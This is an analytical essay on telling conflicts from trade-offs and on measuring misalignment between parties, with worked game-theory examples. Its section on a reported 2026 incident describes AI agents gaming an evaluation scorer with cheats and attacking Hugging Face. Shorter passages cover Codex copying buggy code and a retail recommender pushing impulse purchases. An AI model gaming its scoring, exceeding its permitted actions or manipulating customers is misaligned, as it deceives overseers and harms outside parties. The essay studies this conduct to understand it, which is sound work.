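Trade-offs within a body can look like conflicts too. A growing cheetah has a limited supply of energy, so building more muscle leaves less for brain tissue. Suppose it has the most offspring when it spends 60% of this energy on muscle and 40% on its brain. A gene active in muscle and a gene active in the brain reach the next generation through the same cubs, so both would do best with this split. Queller and Strassmann compare a trade-off to Hamlet's indecision and a conflict to his fight with his uncle.

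Giving the cheetah more food wouldn't show which of the two this is. It would allow more of both muscle and brain tissue, but extra resources can ease a real conflict too, as dredging the ditch did for the farmer and the road-keeper. Gardner and Ubeda's test of giving each party full control is more reliable. Here the split would be the same whichever gene had control, because both genes do best with it.

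Queller and Strassmann count a gene that helps males but harms females as a trade-off, although biologists often call this a sexual conflict. A brother and sister may both carry the gene, but neither can use it to change the other's body, so it gives them no outcome to fight over.

### When someone cares about the route

The alternative-route test can miss a conflict if someone cares how a result comes about. Suppose a charity's director and fundraiser both want money to build a well. The fundraiser would make up a story to get it, but the director wouldn't. A foundation then offers to pay if they send it an honest report, and both happily accept.

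Their dispute has ended, so the test suggests that they disagreed only about means. The table shows what it missed.

| Outcome | Director | Fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
| A well, paid for honestly | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| A well, paid for by lying | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| No well | 2 | 3 |

The fundraiser would lie to get a well, but the director would rather go without one. The foundation's offer made this conflict harmless, but it could return if the foundation withdrew. When an alternative route ends a dispute, the judge should also ask what each party would do without it.

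The table shows the conflict because it counts the route as part of the outcome. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) does the same. In one of its examples, two self-driving cars each carry a passenger by motorway or along the beachfront, and an outcome is the pair of routes the cars take. A passenger who likes looking at the sea can therefore prefer one journey to another even if both end in the same place.

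Taken too far, this approach would turn every dispute about means into a conflict over outcomes. If we counted "upstairs by the stairs" and "upstairs through the window" as different outcomes, Ana and Ben would be misaligned simply because they chose different methods.

A judge can avoid this by including the route only if the person would give something up for it. If the director would accept a smaller grant to avoid lying, honesty belongs in her ranking. If Ben would use the lift for £5, the window hardly matters to him. The best evidence comes from other occasions, such as when the director turned down a dishonest scheme that didn't involve the fundraiser. The judge should also describe the route only in as much detail as these choices require, which for the director includes whether the appeal is true but not the colour of the envelopes, since she doesn't care about that.

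### Two goals that need the same resource

Parties with unrelated goals can still fight over something they both need. Suppose a potter and a baker share a wood-fired oven that has room for either pots or loaves tonight. Neither cares about what the other makes.

| Outcome | Potter | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Pots and bread | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
| Pots only | 1 (tied) | 3 (tied) |
| Bread only | 3 (tied) | 1 (tied) |
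| Neither | 3 (tied) | 3 (tied) |

This is a conflict over outcomes, not over two routes to one result, even though the oven is only a means for both of them. As long as the oven can hold only one batch, they have to choose between "pots only" and "bread only", which they rank in opposite order. A second oven would make the conflict harmless.

Two parties that need the same thing come into conflict only if there isn't enough of it for both and at least one of them can affect who gets it, as with plants that shade each other.

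The judge can distinguish a fight over a resource from hostility by asking whether either party would harm the other for no gain. The potter has no reason to spoil the baker's dough if this wouldn't free the oven. Someone who wanted the baker to fail would spoil it anyway, even if there were a second oven.

The two self-driving cars also compete for a resource. In Sourbut and colleagues' example, a car gets 6 points for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, traffic lowers each car's score by 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The table shows one car's score.

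| This car's route | Other car takes the motorway | Other car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront | 2 | 0 |

Each car scores more on the motorway, whatever the other does. If both take it, each scores 3. If they took different roads, they would average 4, but each would rather be the one on the motorway. Neither car's score depends on how well the other does, so they conflict only because they can't both have the motorway to themselves.

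### Dividing the loss between alignment and ability

The cars choose routes on behalf of their passengers, who may want something different. Sourbut and colleagues call this a *delegation game*. They identify four reasons why it can go badly for the passengers:

- A car's preferences may differ from its passenger's.
- A car may be bad at getting what it prefers.
- The cars' preferences may conflict with each other.
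- The cars may be bad at cooperating.

They measure a car's own ability by how close it comes to its best possible score, given what the other car does:

ability = (score − worst possible score) / (best possible score − worst possible score).

If the other car is on the motorway, this car can score 3 by taking the motorway too or 2 by taking the beachfront. If it takes the motorway 90% of the time, it scores 2.9 on average, so its ability is (2.9 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 0.9. This number doesn't depend on what the passenger wants, so a car can be very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any level of alignment can occur with any level of ability.

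Their main theorem gives an upper limit on how far the passengers' average result can fall below the best possible average. The limit is the sum of four parts: the loss from differences between the cars' preferences and their passengers', the loss from each car's mistakes, the loss from failing to cooperate, and a remainder. The remainder is zero if all the cars have the same preferences, or if the ratio between the strength of a car's preferences and the strength of its passenger's is the same for every car.

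In an invented example, the first passenger loves the sea, and values the beachfront at 6 and the motorway at 2. The second passenger has the same preferences as the cars, and traffic is as bad for both passengers as it is for the cars. The passengers do best if the first car takes the beachfront and the second takes the motorway.

| Problem | Routes taken | Passengers' average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
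| None | First car on the beachfront, second on the motorway | 6 | 0 |
| First car prefers the motorway | Both on the motorway | 1 | 5 |
| First car shares its passenger's preferences but miscalculates | Both on the motorway | 1 | 5 |
| First car prefers the motorway, but the cars take turns using it | Alternating | 4 | 2 |

In the second and third rows, the cars take the same routes and the passengers lose the same amount, but only the second row involves a conflict between the first car and its passenger. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer could give the first car a better map or more time to plan. The car should then switch to the beachfront if it shares its passenger's preferences, but it will stay on the motorway if it prefers it. The last row shows that better cooperation between the cars can recover part of the loss without changing what either car prefers.

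The theorem only limits the total loss, so it can't be used to work out exactly how much of the loss each problem caused. The limit also becomes less precise in larger games. In a simulation with small random games, Sourbut and colleagues found that the people did better as each of the four measures improved. Alignment mattered more than ability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games.

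They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations of 100 random games. Alignment was much easier to estimate than ability. To measure ability, an observer has to compare what a system achieved with what it could have achieved, and may never see the better result.

### Whether a system could have done better

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed a way to check what a system could have done. This paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer programs. Under its test, a model is misaligned if it produces output B when the user would prefer output A, and it is capable of both:

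- producing A instead, and
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The test includes abilities that a model doesn't normally show. A model counts as capable if a better prompt or a little extra training brings the ability out, or if the model can do another task that requires it.

The researchers tested Codex on 158 programming problems. Before some of the problems, they showed it three solved examples, which were either all correct or all contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

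Codex wrote better code when given correct examples, so it had the ability to do so. The researchers assumed that a little training would enable it to recognise the instruction, but didn't test whether it could tell what the user wanted. They concluded that it was misaligned.

Codex's behavior fits the conflict definition if Codex ranks code that matches the examples above code that works, while the user does the opposite. The researchers suggest something similar when they say Codex is better described as trying to continue the text than as trying to help. A simple lack of ability doesn't explain why the gap grew as the models improved.

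One objection is that the buggy examples may have left Codex unable to write good code. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much, because the bugs were ordinary mistakes and Codex's training data included plenty of poor code. They also admitted in a footnote that their definition had other problems.

Barnes (2021), in *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, encouraged others to use the test, which she had helped to develop. Readers raised several more objections:

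- **Users want more than one thing.** A user may want code that is short and clear as well as correct. A model that falls short on one of these may have done better on another. Barnes agreed, and suggested letting A be the best answer overall and B be any worse answer. She expected that this would rarely change the verdict.
- **Success doesn't show which abilities a model used.** We may think that a task requires a certain ability when the model is solving it another way. Barnes accepted that the test needs some assumptions about what happens inside the model. She added that a model might use knowledge in its plans that it can't express in its answers, much as people know things they can't put into words.
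- **Extra training may add a new ability.** If a model succeeds only after training, it may not have been capable before. Barnes had no precise rule for how much training was too much.

The test can also count a careless mistake as misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that tells someone to walk to a car wash instead of driving, and calls this misalignment because it isn't what the user intended. The 2021 test might also count it as misalignment, since the model probably knows that the car has to be at the car wash and that the user wants it clean.

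But one silly answer doesn't show that a model ranks a dirty car above a clean one. We could learn more by asking it the same question many times. If it usually tells the user to drive, the bad answer was probably a slip, but if it always tells them to walk, the error has a more stable cause.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated questions to study whether models fail in consistent ways. They divided a model's error into two parts:

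error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the table, four invented models each answer the same question four times. The correct answer is 100.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
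|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 80, 100, 80, 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 99, 101, 99, 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last model is nearly right every time, but its error-incoherence is the maximum possible because the measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their size.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all now dated. The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they applied the same idea to the probabilities a model gave each option.

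Their clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also require more reasoning, so for each science question, the researchers split a model's answers into those with more reasoning than its median and those with less. The answers with more reasoning had much less consistent errors, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

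The results for larger or more intelligent systems were mixed:

| Comparison | Consistency of errors |
|---|---|
| Larger Qwen3 models on easy questions | Higher |
| Larger Qwen3 models on the hardest questions | Lower, but the trend was noisy |
| Larger models trained to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curve | Lower |
| People, animals, organisations and AI models that survey participants judged more intelligent | Lower, in the opinion of other participants |

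Averaging several answers made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged up to 32 at a time. As expected, doubling the number of answers in each average roughly halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is harder when a system acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. Their study didn't test such goals because its tasks had clear correct answers. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently.

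*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, objects that a consistent error may come from a lack of ability. In the curve experiment, smaller models had more bias because they couldn't follow the correct path, not because they had a different goal. An archer with a bent bow may always miss to the left without preferring to. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, replied that a lack of ability could cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but straightening the bow would correct the archer's misses and wouldn't resolve a conflict over outcomes, so low error-incoherence doesn't establish misalignment.

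High error-incoherence doesn't rule out misalignment either. Suppose an accountant steals £1,000 every month but takes it from a different account each time. His behaviour looks inconsistent if we record only which account he used, but consistent if we record how much money is missing. The judge therefore has to measure variation in the outcome, not in the means.

The post also objects that in most of the experiments, errors stayed equally consistent or became more so as models grew, and that a dangerous model could have high error-incoherence if its total error was tiny. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the result for model size depends on how much weight we give each experiment. He also argued that a model whose unwanted goals varied from one attempt to the next would be less worrying than one that always pursued the same goal. The team later revised its summary of the study to describe the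 relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

The finding about longer reasoning may also have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer arguments can make more of the answer options seem plausible. If so, the pattern might come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, which have different causes and need different fixes.

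### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

These tests can help us interpret the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity evaluation. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

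OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the evaluation. The investigators found that the agents were trying to get the automated scorer to accept cheats, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the contractor from Redwood. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the problems were impossible, and that the attack became part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring.

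If a problem had an honest solution, an agent could get a good score in a way OpenAI also wanted. But if the problem was impossible, the agent could only cheat or fail. OpenAI would have preferred an honest failure, but the agents tried to cheat. This resembles the dispute between the director and the fundraiser when they have no honest way to pay for the well. It suggests a conflict over outcomes, unless the agents mistakenly believed that OpenAI would accept the cheating.

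A lack of ability is a less likely explanation. METR's report, as posted on LessWrong, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Applying the 2021 test to the other agents would require evidence that they could also recognise the problem and refuse.

The behaviour also looks more consistent than a series of unrelated mistakes, because many agents worked towards the same result for several days. But they were in contact with each other, so we can't treat their actions as 1,200 independent attempts. A few agents may have started the effort and persuaded the rest.

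The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

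The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents. Researchers could then offer the same models another way to score well, for example by repeating the evaluation in a secure setting and awarding full marks for correctly reporting that a problem is impossible. If the models stopped cheating, this would suggest that they had been pursuing a good score rather than the attack for its own sake. They might cheat again whenever honesty would lower their score, so the researchers would also need to test them without the new scoring rule.

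## Measuring how much two systems conflict

A judge who finds that two parties' preferences conflict can then measure how much. Game theorists call a situation a *game* if each party's result depends on what the others do, and a *payoff* is a number for how much a party values an outcome. The scale runs from *common-payoff games*, in which every outcome is worth the same to both players, to *constant-sum games*, in which their payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Most pairs of parties fall in between, and there are several ways to score how much they conflict.

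The standard example of a mixed case is the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other. In the version here, Ida and Tom fish the same lake, and each can fish lightly or heavily. The table shows their monthly profits in thousands of pounds, with Ida's first.

| | Tom fishes lightly | Tom fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Ida fishes lightly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
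| **Ida fishes heavily** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ida and Tom each earn more by fishing heavily, whatever the other does. But if both fish heavily, each earns 1, when each could have earned 3.

### Comparing rankings

The simplest method is to go through every pair of outcomes and count how many the two parties rank in the same order. *Kendall's tau* turns this count into a score:

tau = (pairs ranked alike − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs.

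Kendall's tau is +1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ida and Tom have four possible outcomes, which make six pairs. Both prefer (3, 3) to (1, 1), but they rank the other five pairs in opposite orders, so tau is (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. The table compares Ida and Tom with the people who cared about the reservoir.

| Parties | Pairs ranked alike | Pairs ranked in opposite orders | Tau |
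|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and road-keeper | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Farmer and rival grower | 2 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Ida and Tom | 1 | 5 | −0.67 |
| Farmer and saboteur | 0 | 6 | −1 |

Tau gives every pair of outcomes the same weight, however much the pair matters. Ida and Tom agree about only one pair, but it is the most useful one to them because it shows that both would gain if they stopped overfishing. Conversely, tau is almost exactly 1 for two people who disagree only about the top two of a thousand outcomes, even if those two are the only ones they can choose between.

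### Correlating payoffs

Tau also ignores how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another. Zizzo (2000), in *Game Harmony*, suggests measuring how far the players' payoffs rise and fall together. For two players, this can be the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of their payoffs divided by the product of their standard deviations:

*r* = cov(*u*₁, *u*₂) / (*s*₁ × *s*₂).

Ida's and Tom's payoffs both have a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 3.6875. Their covariance is −2.5625, so *r* is −2.5625/3.6875 = −0.69. Zizzo also suggests the Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to ranks instead of payoffs and gives −0.8.

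In *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (2004), Zizzo proves that the Pearson correlation is −1 in every two-player constant-sum game and +1 in every game of pure coordination. He also proves that multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation. We could therefore measure Ida's results in pounds and Tom's in kilos of fish and get the same correlation, as long as every kilo were worth as much to Tom as any other.

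Both scores use all the outcomes, including ones the players are unlikely to reach. Zizzo explains that a score based only on the outcome the players reach would miss the conflict in a prisoner's dilemma. If Ida and Tom both fish heavily, they earn the same amount, so their earnings don't show that their interests diverge.

The correlation helps predict what people do. In experiments Zizzo reports, people tended to cooperate more in games with higher scores. The correlation between a game's score and its average rate of cooperation ranged from 0.56 to 0.96, depending on the games and on what the researchers counted as cooperating. It was above 0.8 for well-known games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and weaker for randomly generated ones. In *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, Zizzo and Tan explained around half of the variation in average cooperation with simple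 statistical models.

But these scores measure potential conflict, so they can't show whether the parties will fight. *Conflict, interest and strategy* makes this criticism of an earlier measure, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1970. The paper argues that two people's chances of an open clash also depend on their strategic positions, such as how much each risks by refusing to back down.

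For more than two players, Zizzo averages the correlations between every pair. This average can't always reach −1. Suppose one of three people will receive £12 and the others nothing. The correlation between any two of them is only −0.5, because when one loses, the other may lose as well. The average for a group of three therefore isn't directly comparable with the score for a pair.

### How the list of outcomes changes the score

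Suppose either Ida or Tom could also poison the lake, which would leave each of them 10 worse off. Neither has any reason to do this, and their dispute about fishing is the same as before. But adding this outcome to the list changes the scores a great deal.

| Outcomes included | Tau | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| The original four and a poisoned lake | 0 | +0.81 |
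| The original four, with two identical ways for Ida to fish heavily | −0.60 | −0.66 |

The poisoned lake adds four pairs that Ida and Tom rank alike, which cancel most of the opposed pairs. It affects the correlation even more because it is so much worse than everything else. Almost any two parties will look well aligned if the list includes enough disasters that both would hate.

In the last row, Ida has two nets that work equally well, and we listed each as a separate choice. Zizzo recognises this problem and recommends merging choices that have the same effects.

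A judge should therefore choose the outcomes before calculating a score, and include only those that the parties might realistically bring about. If the poisoned lake is a real danger, the judge could give one score with it and one without it.

### Splitting a game into a shared part and an opposed part

A single score can't show both what the parties are fighting over and what they could gain together. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, separate the two. For each outcome, they calculate

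shared part = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2,

opposed part = (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2.

The first player's payoff is the shared part plus the opposed part, and the second player's is the shared part minus the opposed part. Every two-player game is therefore the sum of a common-payoff game and a constant-sum game.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fish lightly | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only Ida fishes heavily | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
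| Only Tom fishes heavily | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Both fish heavily | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Ida and Tom both switch from heavy to light fishing, the shared part rises from 1 to 3 and the opposed part stays at 0. A score of −0.69 does not show this improvement.

The split also explains where the correlation comes from. The variance of the shared part is 0.5625 and the variance of the opposed part is 3.125. Together they make 3.6875, the variance of each person's profits, so the opposed part accounts for about 85% of the variation. When both players' payoffs have the same variance, as they do here, the correlation is

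(0.5625 − 3.125) / (0.5625 + 3.125) = −0.69.

Kalai and Kalai developed the split to work out a fair agreement between two players who can pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| $3 vendor | $1 vendor | Profits | Shared part | Opposed part |
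|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220 | 20 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340 | 260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200 | 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 between them. They could make $680 if the $1 vendor went to the airport, but that vendor would earn only $80.

To find a fair payment, Kalai and Kalai solve the two parts separately. The highest shared part is 340. In the opposed part, the $3 vendor wants a high number and the $1 vendor wants a low one, so both choose the beach, which gives 100. The $3 vendor should end up with 340 + 100 = $440 and the $1 vendor with 340 − 100 = $240. They can get these amounts if the $3 vendor takes the beach and pays the other $160. Both earn more than they would without an agreement.

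This method needs both players' payoffs on a common scale, such as money that is worth the same to each of them. If we counted Tom's profits in units of £500 instead of £1,000, his payoffs would double. The shared part would then be 4.5 when both fish lightly and 5 when only Tom fishes heavily, so changing the units would change which outcome looked best for the pair. Tau and the correlation would stay the same.

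The agreement also requires players who can make binding promises and payments. In their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai add that their solution works only for two players, although the split itself can be extended to more.

### Scoring what one party does for the other

In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner asked how to score the alignment of two players whose interests are neither fully shared nor fully opposed. He thought the score might need to differ by direction, because one player may look after the other's interests without the other doing the same. A correlation can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

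Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, proposed measuring how well one player's action serves the other. To score Tom's alignment with Ida, we keep Ida's action fixed and calculate

(Ida's payoff − the worst Tom could have given her) / (the best Tom could have given her − the worst).

Suppose Ida fishes lightly. She earns 3 if Tom also fishes lightly and 0 if he fishes heavily, so his alignment with her is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If he fishes lightly in three months out of four, she earns 2.25 on average and his alignment with her is 0.75. When Ida fishes lightly and Tom fishes heavily, her alignment with him is 1, even though his with her is 0.

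Turner thought this measure solved the problem, but one reply objected that it scores an action, not a player or a game. When people call an AI aligned, they usually mean that it would tend to act in ways that suit them across many situations, not that it did so once.

The formula doesn't include Tom's own preferences. If he wanted to ruin Ida but wrongly believed that light fishing would do it, he would score 1. We can account for his preferences by assuming that he always does what is best for himself. He would then fish heavily and score 0, but he would also score 0 in a constant-sum game, so the score would no longer distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from complete opposition.

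Kosoy's score is therefore more useful for judging conduct than for judging misalignment. It resembles Sourbut and colleagues' measure of ability, except that it is based on the other party's payoff.

Turner also supervised a project that produced a different score. This score is the highest total the players can reach minus the total they would have if each could get their favourite outcome at once. Ida and Tom can reach a total of 6, and each would earn 5 in their favourite outcome, so their score is 6 − 10 = −4.

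This score is 0 when some outcome is best for both players and negative when their first choices conflict. Both players' payoffs must be measured on a common scale, and one unlikely outcome can dominate the score. If Ida and Tom each had a small chance of finding a treasure worth 1,000 that would leave the other with nothing, their score would fall to −1,000.

### Common interest between signallers

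Whether two parties agree may depend on the state of the world. Suppose a lookout bird sees which predator is coming, and another bird hears its call and must choose a response. The birds may want the same response to a hawk but different responses to a snake.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, study such cases with a simple model of a sender and a receiver. One of three equally likely states occurs, and only the sender sees which. The sender chooses one of three signals, and the receiver responds with one of three acts. Each party's payoff depends on the state and the act, but not on the signal.

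Their measure of common interest, *C*, is closely related to Kendall's tau. In each state, the three acts make three pairs, so there are nine pairs altogether:

*C* = 1 − (pairs that the sender and receiver rank in opposite orders) / 9.

In one of their examples, the parties rank two of the three pairs in opposite orders in one state, none in another and all three in the last. They disagree on five of nine rankings, so *C* is 1 − 5/9 = 0.44. *C* is 1 if the parties agree completely in every state and 0 if their rankings are always reversed.

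To find out how common interest affects communication, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 random games for each value of *C* and used a computer to look for *Nash equilibria*, in which neither party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They counted an equilibrium as using information if the receiver's acts depended at least partly on the state, which requires informative signals and a receiver that responds to them.

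The higher *C* was, the more games had such an equilibrium. This finding agrees with Crawford and Sobel's result that messages can carry more information when preferences are closer, but it covers games with a much wider range of payoffs. Even complete agreement didn't guarantee communication, because in about one in nine of those games the same act was best in every state, so the receiver didn't need to know the state.

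More surprisingly, a few games had informative signals when *C* was 0. The table shows a simplified example, with the sender's payoff first.

| Receiver's act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender and receiver rank the acts in reverse order in every state. Suppose the sender signals "red" in state 1 and "blue" in state 3, and tosses a coin to choose between them in state 2. Suppose also that the receiver responds to "red" with act 1, and to "blue" with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise.

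When the receiver sees "red", it chooses act 1, which gives it 4.67 on average, while act 3 would give it 4. If it knew that "red" meant state 1, it would choose act 3 and get 6 instead of 5, but there is a one in three chance that "red" means state 2, where act 3 gives it nothing. The sender has no reason to switch signals in state 1 either, because it gets 5 from "red" and would average only 4 from "blue".

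The receiver's acts then carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. The arrangement is fragile because the receiver would lose nothing by ignoring the calls and always choosing act 1.

This works because a compromise is possible even though *C* is 0. In state 1, the sender and receiver both value act 1 almost as much as their favourite, but *C* depends only on how they rank the acts. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez tried a stricter measure that adds an imaginary act to each state, whose value to each party is the average of the other three. Both parties prefer act 1 to this imaginary act in state 1, so their common interest is above 0 on the stricter measure.

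They also found games where signals were informative even though the stricter measure was 0. They don't claim this can happen in constant-sum games, where the parties have nothing to gain together. So two systems that exchange useful signals may still rank every act in opposite orders, but their conflict is probably not total.

Natural selection may not lead a population to the model's equilibria, the computer may have missed some of them, and the random payoffs may not resemble those of real animals.

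### Conflict in a population

A judge may also want to know how much conflict there is in a whole group. The score that Kierans and colleagues propose is the chance that two agents drawn at random from the group hold incompatible goals in a given problem area. If all the goals exclude one another, this is

score = Σ 2*n*<sub>g</sub>*n*<sub>h</sub> / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where *n* is the number of agents, *n*<sub>g</sub> and *n*<sub>h</sub> are the numbers who hold goals *g* and *h*, and the sum covers every pair of different goals.

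Suppose ten neighbours have one bench to place. If six want it by the pond and four by the road, the score is 2 × 6 × 4/(10 × 9) = 0.53. If only one wants it by the road, the score is 0.2.

The highest possible score depends on the size of the group and the number of goals. Two people who want different things score 1, but a million people divided equally between two goals score only about 0.5, because about half of all possible pairs agree. In a large population with *k* goals, the score can't be much higher than (*k* − 1)/*k*.

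To allow for partly compatible goals, Kierans and colleagues give each pair of goals a conflict value from 0 to 1. They multiply this value by √(*w*₁*w*₂), where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are how much each agent cares about the problem area, and average the results over all pairs of agents.

One case study involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's AI system for recommending products. When the customer buys groceries, they want convenience and low prices, and the system's familiar suggestions save them time. Late at night, the same system persuades them to buy holiday decorations they don't need and later return. The system aims for the most valuable basket both times, but for household items the customer wants to avoid buying on impulse.

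| Pair | Conflict over food | Weight for food | Conflict over household items | Weight for household items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Customer and AI system | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Retailer and AI system | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.84 |

Multiplying each conflict value by its weight and averaging gives 0.09 for food and 0.42 for household items. The overall score is the average of the two, 0.26. Kierans and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the method and did not measure them in a real shop.

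The overall score is less useful than the separate ones, because adding areas where everyone agrees lowers it. If we included a third area with no conflict, such as keeping the shop from burning down, the overall score would fall from 0.26 to 0.17. Kierans and colleagues saw a similar effect when they simulated 1,000 self-driving cars and pedestrians. The score almost always stayed low, even when the goals conflicted completely, because there were eight problem areas and most had low weights.

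The choice of population can hide a conflict too. Suppose the shop has 100 customers, all with the same goals as the original one. The score for household items falls from 0.42 to 0.02, because nearly every pair we could draw is two customers who agree. Yet each customer conflicts with the AI system as much as before.

The model leaves out differences in power and treats the retailer as one agent among many. Kierans and colleagues advise against giving some agents more weight, because they want the measure to help align AI fairly. A judge can avoid the problem by scoring only pairs of a customer and either the retailer or the AI system. The average for household items is then 0.51, however many identical customers there are.

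### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends mainly on what the judge knows about the parties' preferences.

| Measure | What the judge needs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | Each party's ranking | The strengths of preference are unknown |
| Payoff correlation | Strengths of preference, each on its own scale | Some outcomes matter much more than others |
| Shared and opposed parts | Strengths of preference on a common scale | The parties may be able to make a deal |
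| Kosoy's score | One party's strengths of preference, and what the other party could have done | The question is how well an action served someone |
| Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's *C* | Each party's ranking in every state | One party signals to the other |
| Kierans and colleagues' score | Each agent's goal and how far the goals conflict | There are many agents |

For a system without a mind, rankings are usually the safest choice. A thermostat's behaviour shows that it steers towards 22°C, but not how strong that preference is compared with another thermostat's. For the two thermostats that shared a room, one set to 22°C and the other to 18°C, tau is −1 if we consider whole degrees from 18 to 22. If we add 10, 11 and 12°C, which are too cold for both, tau rises to +0.29, so a judge should use the temperatures that the room can reach.

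For living things, fitness often shows how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. In the four visits to flowers described earlier, the correlation between the plants' seeds and the bees' offspring is −0.94. But seeds and bee offspring have no common unit, so we shouldn't split this game into shared and opposed parts. That split suits two genes in one body better, because we can count the expected copies of each. When a biologist can change one party's trait, the fitness the other would gain or lose is often more informative than any overall score.

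*C* also works for simple organisms, because it needs only rankings and the model's signals don't require understanding. Kierans and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their own measure to cells and ecosystems. To apply their measure to parasites, for example, someone would first have to decide what counts as a parasite's goal and how much two such goals conflict.

A judge who knows the strengths of preference can usefully calculate both tau and the correlation. A large difference between them suggests that a few outcomes matter far more than the rest, and the judge should look at those outcomes separately. Neither score measures how much of a bad result came from conflict and how much from poor ability. Measuring that requires the kind of analysis that Sourbut and colleagues use.

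Along with any score, the judge should say which outcomes it covers and whether both parties would prefer some other outcome to the present one. For Ida and Tom, the judge could usefully report that they rank five of six pairs of outcomes in opposite orders, that their payoffs have a correlation of −0.69, and that each would earn £2,000 a month more if both fished lightly.
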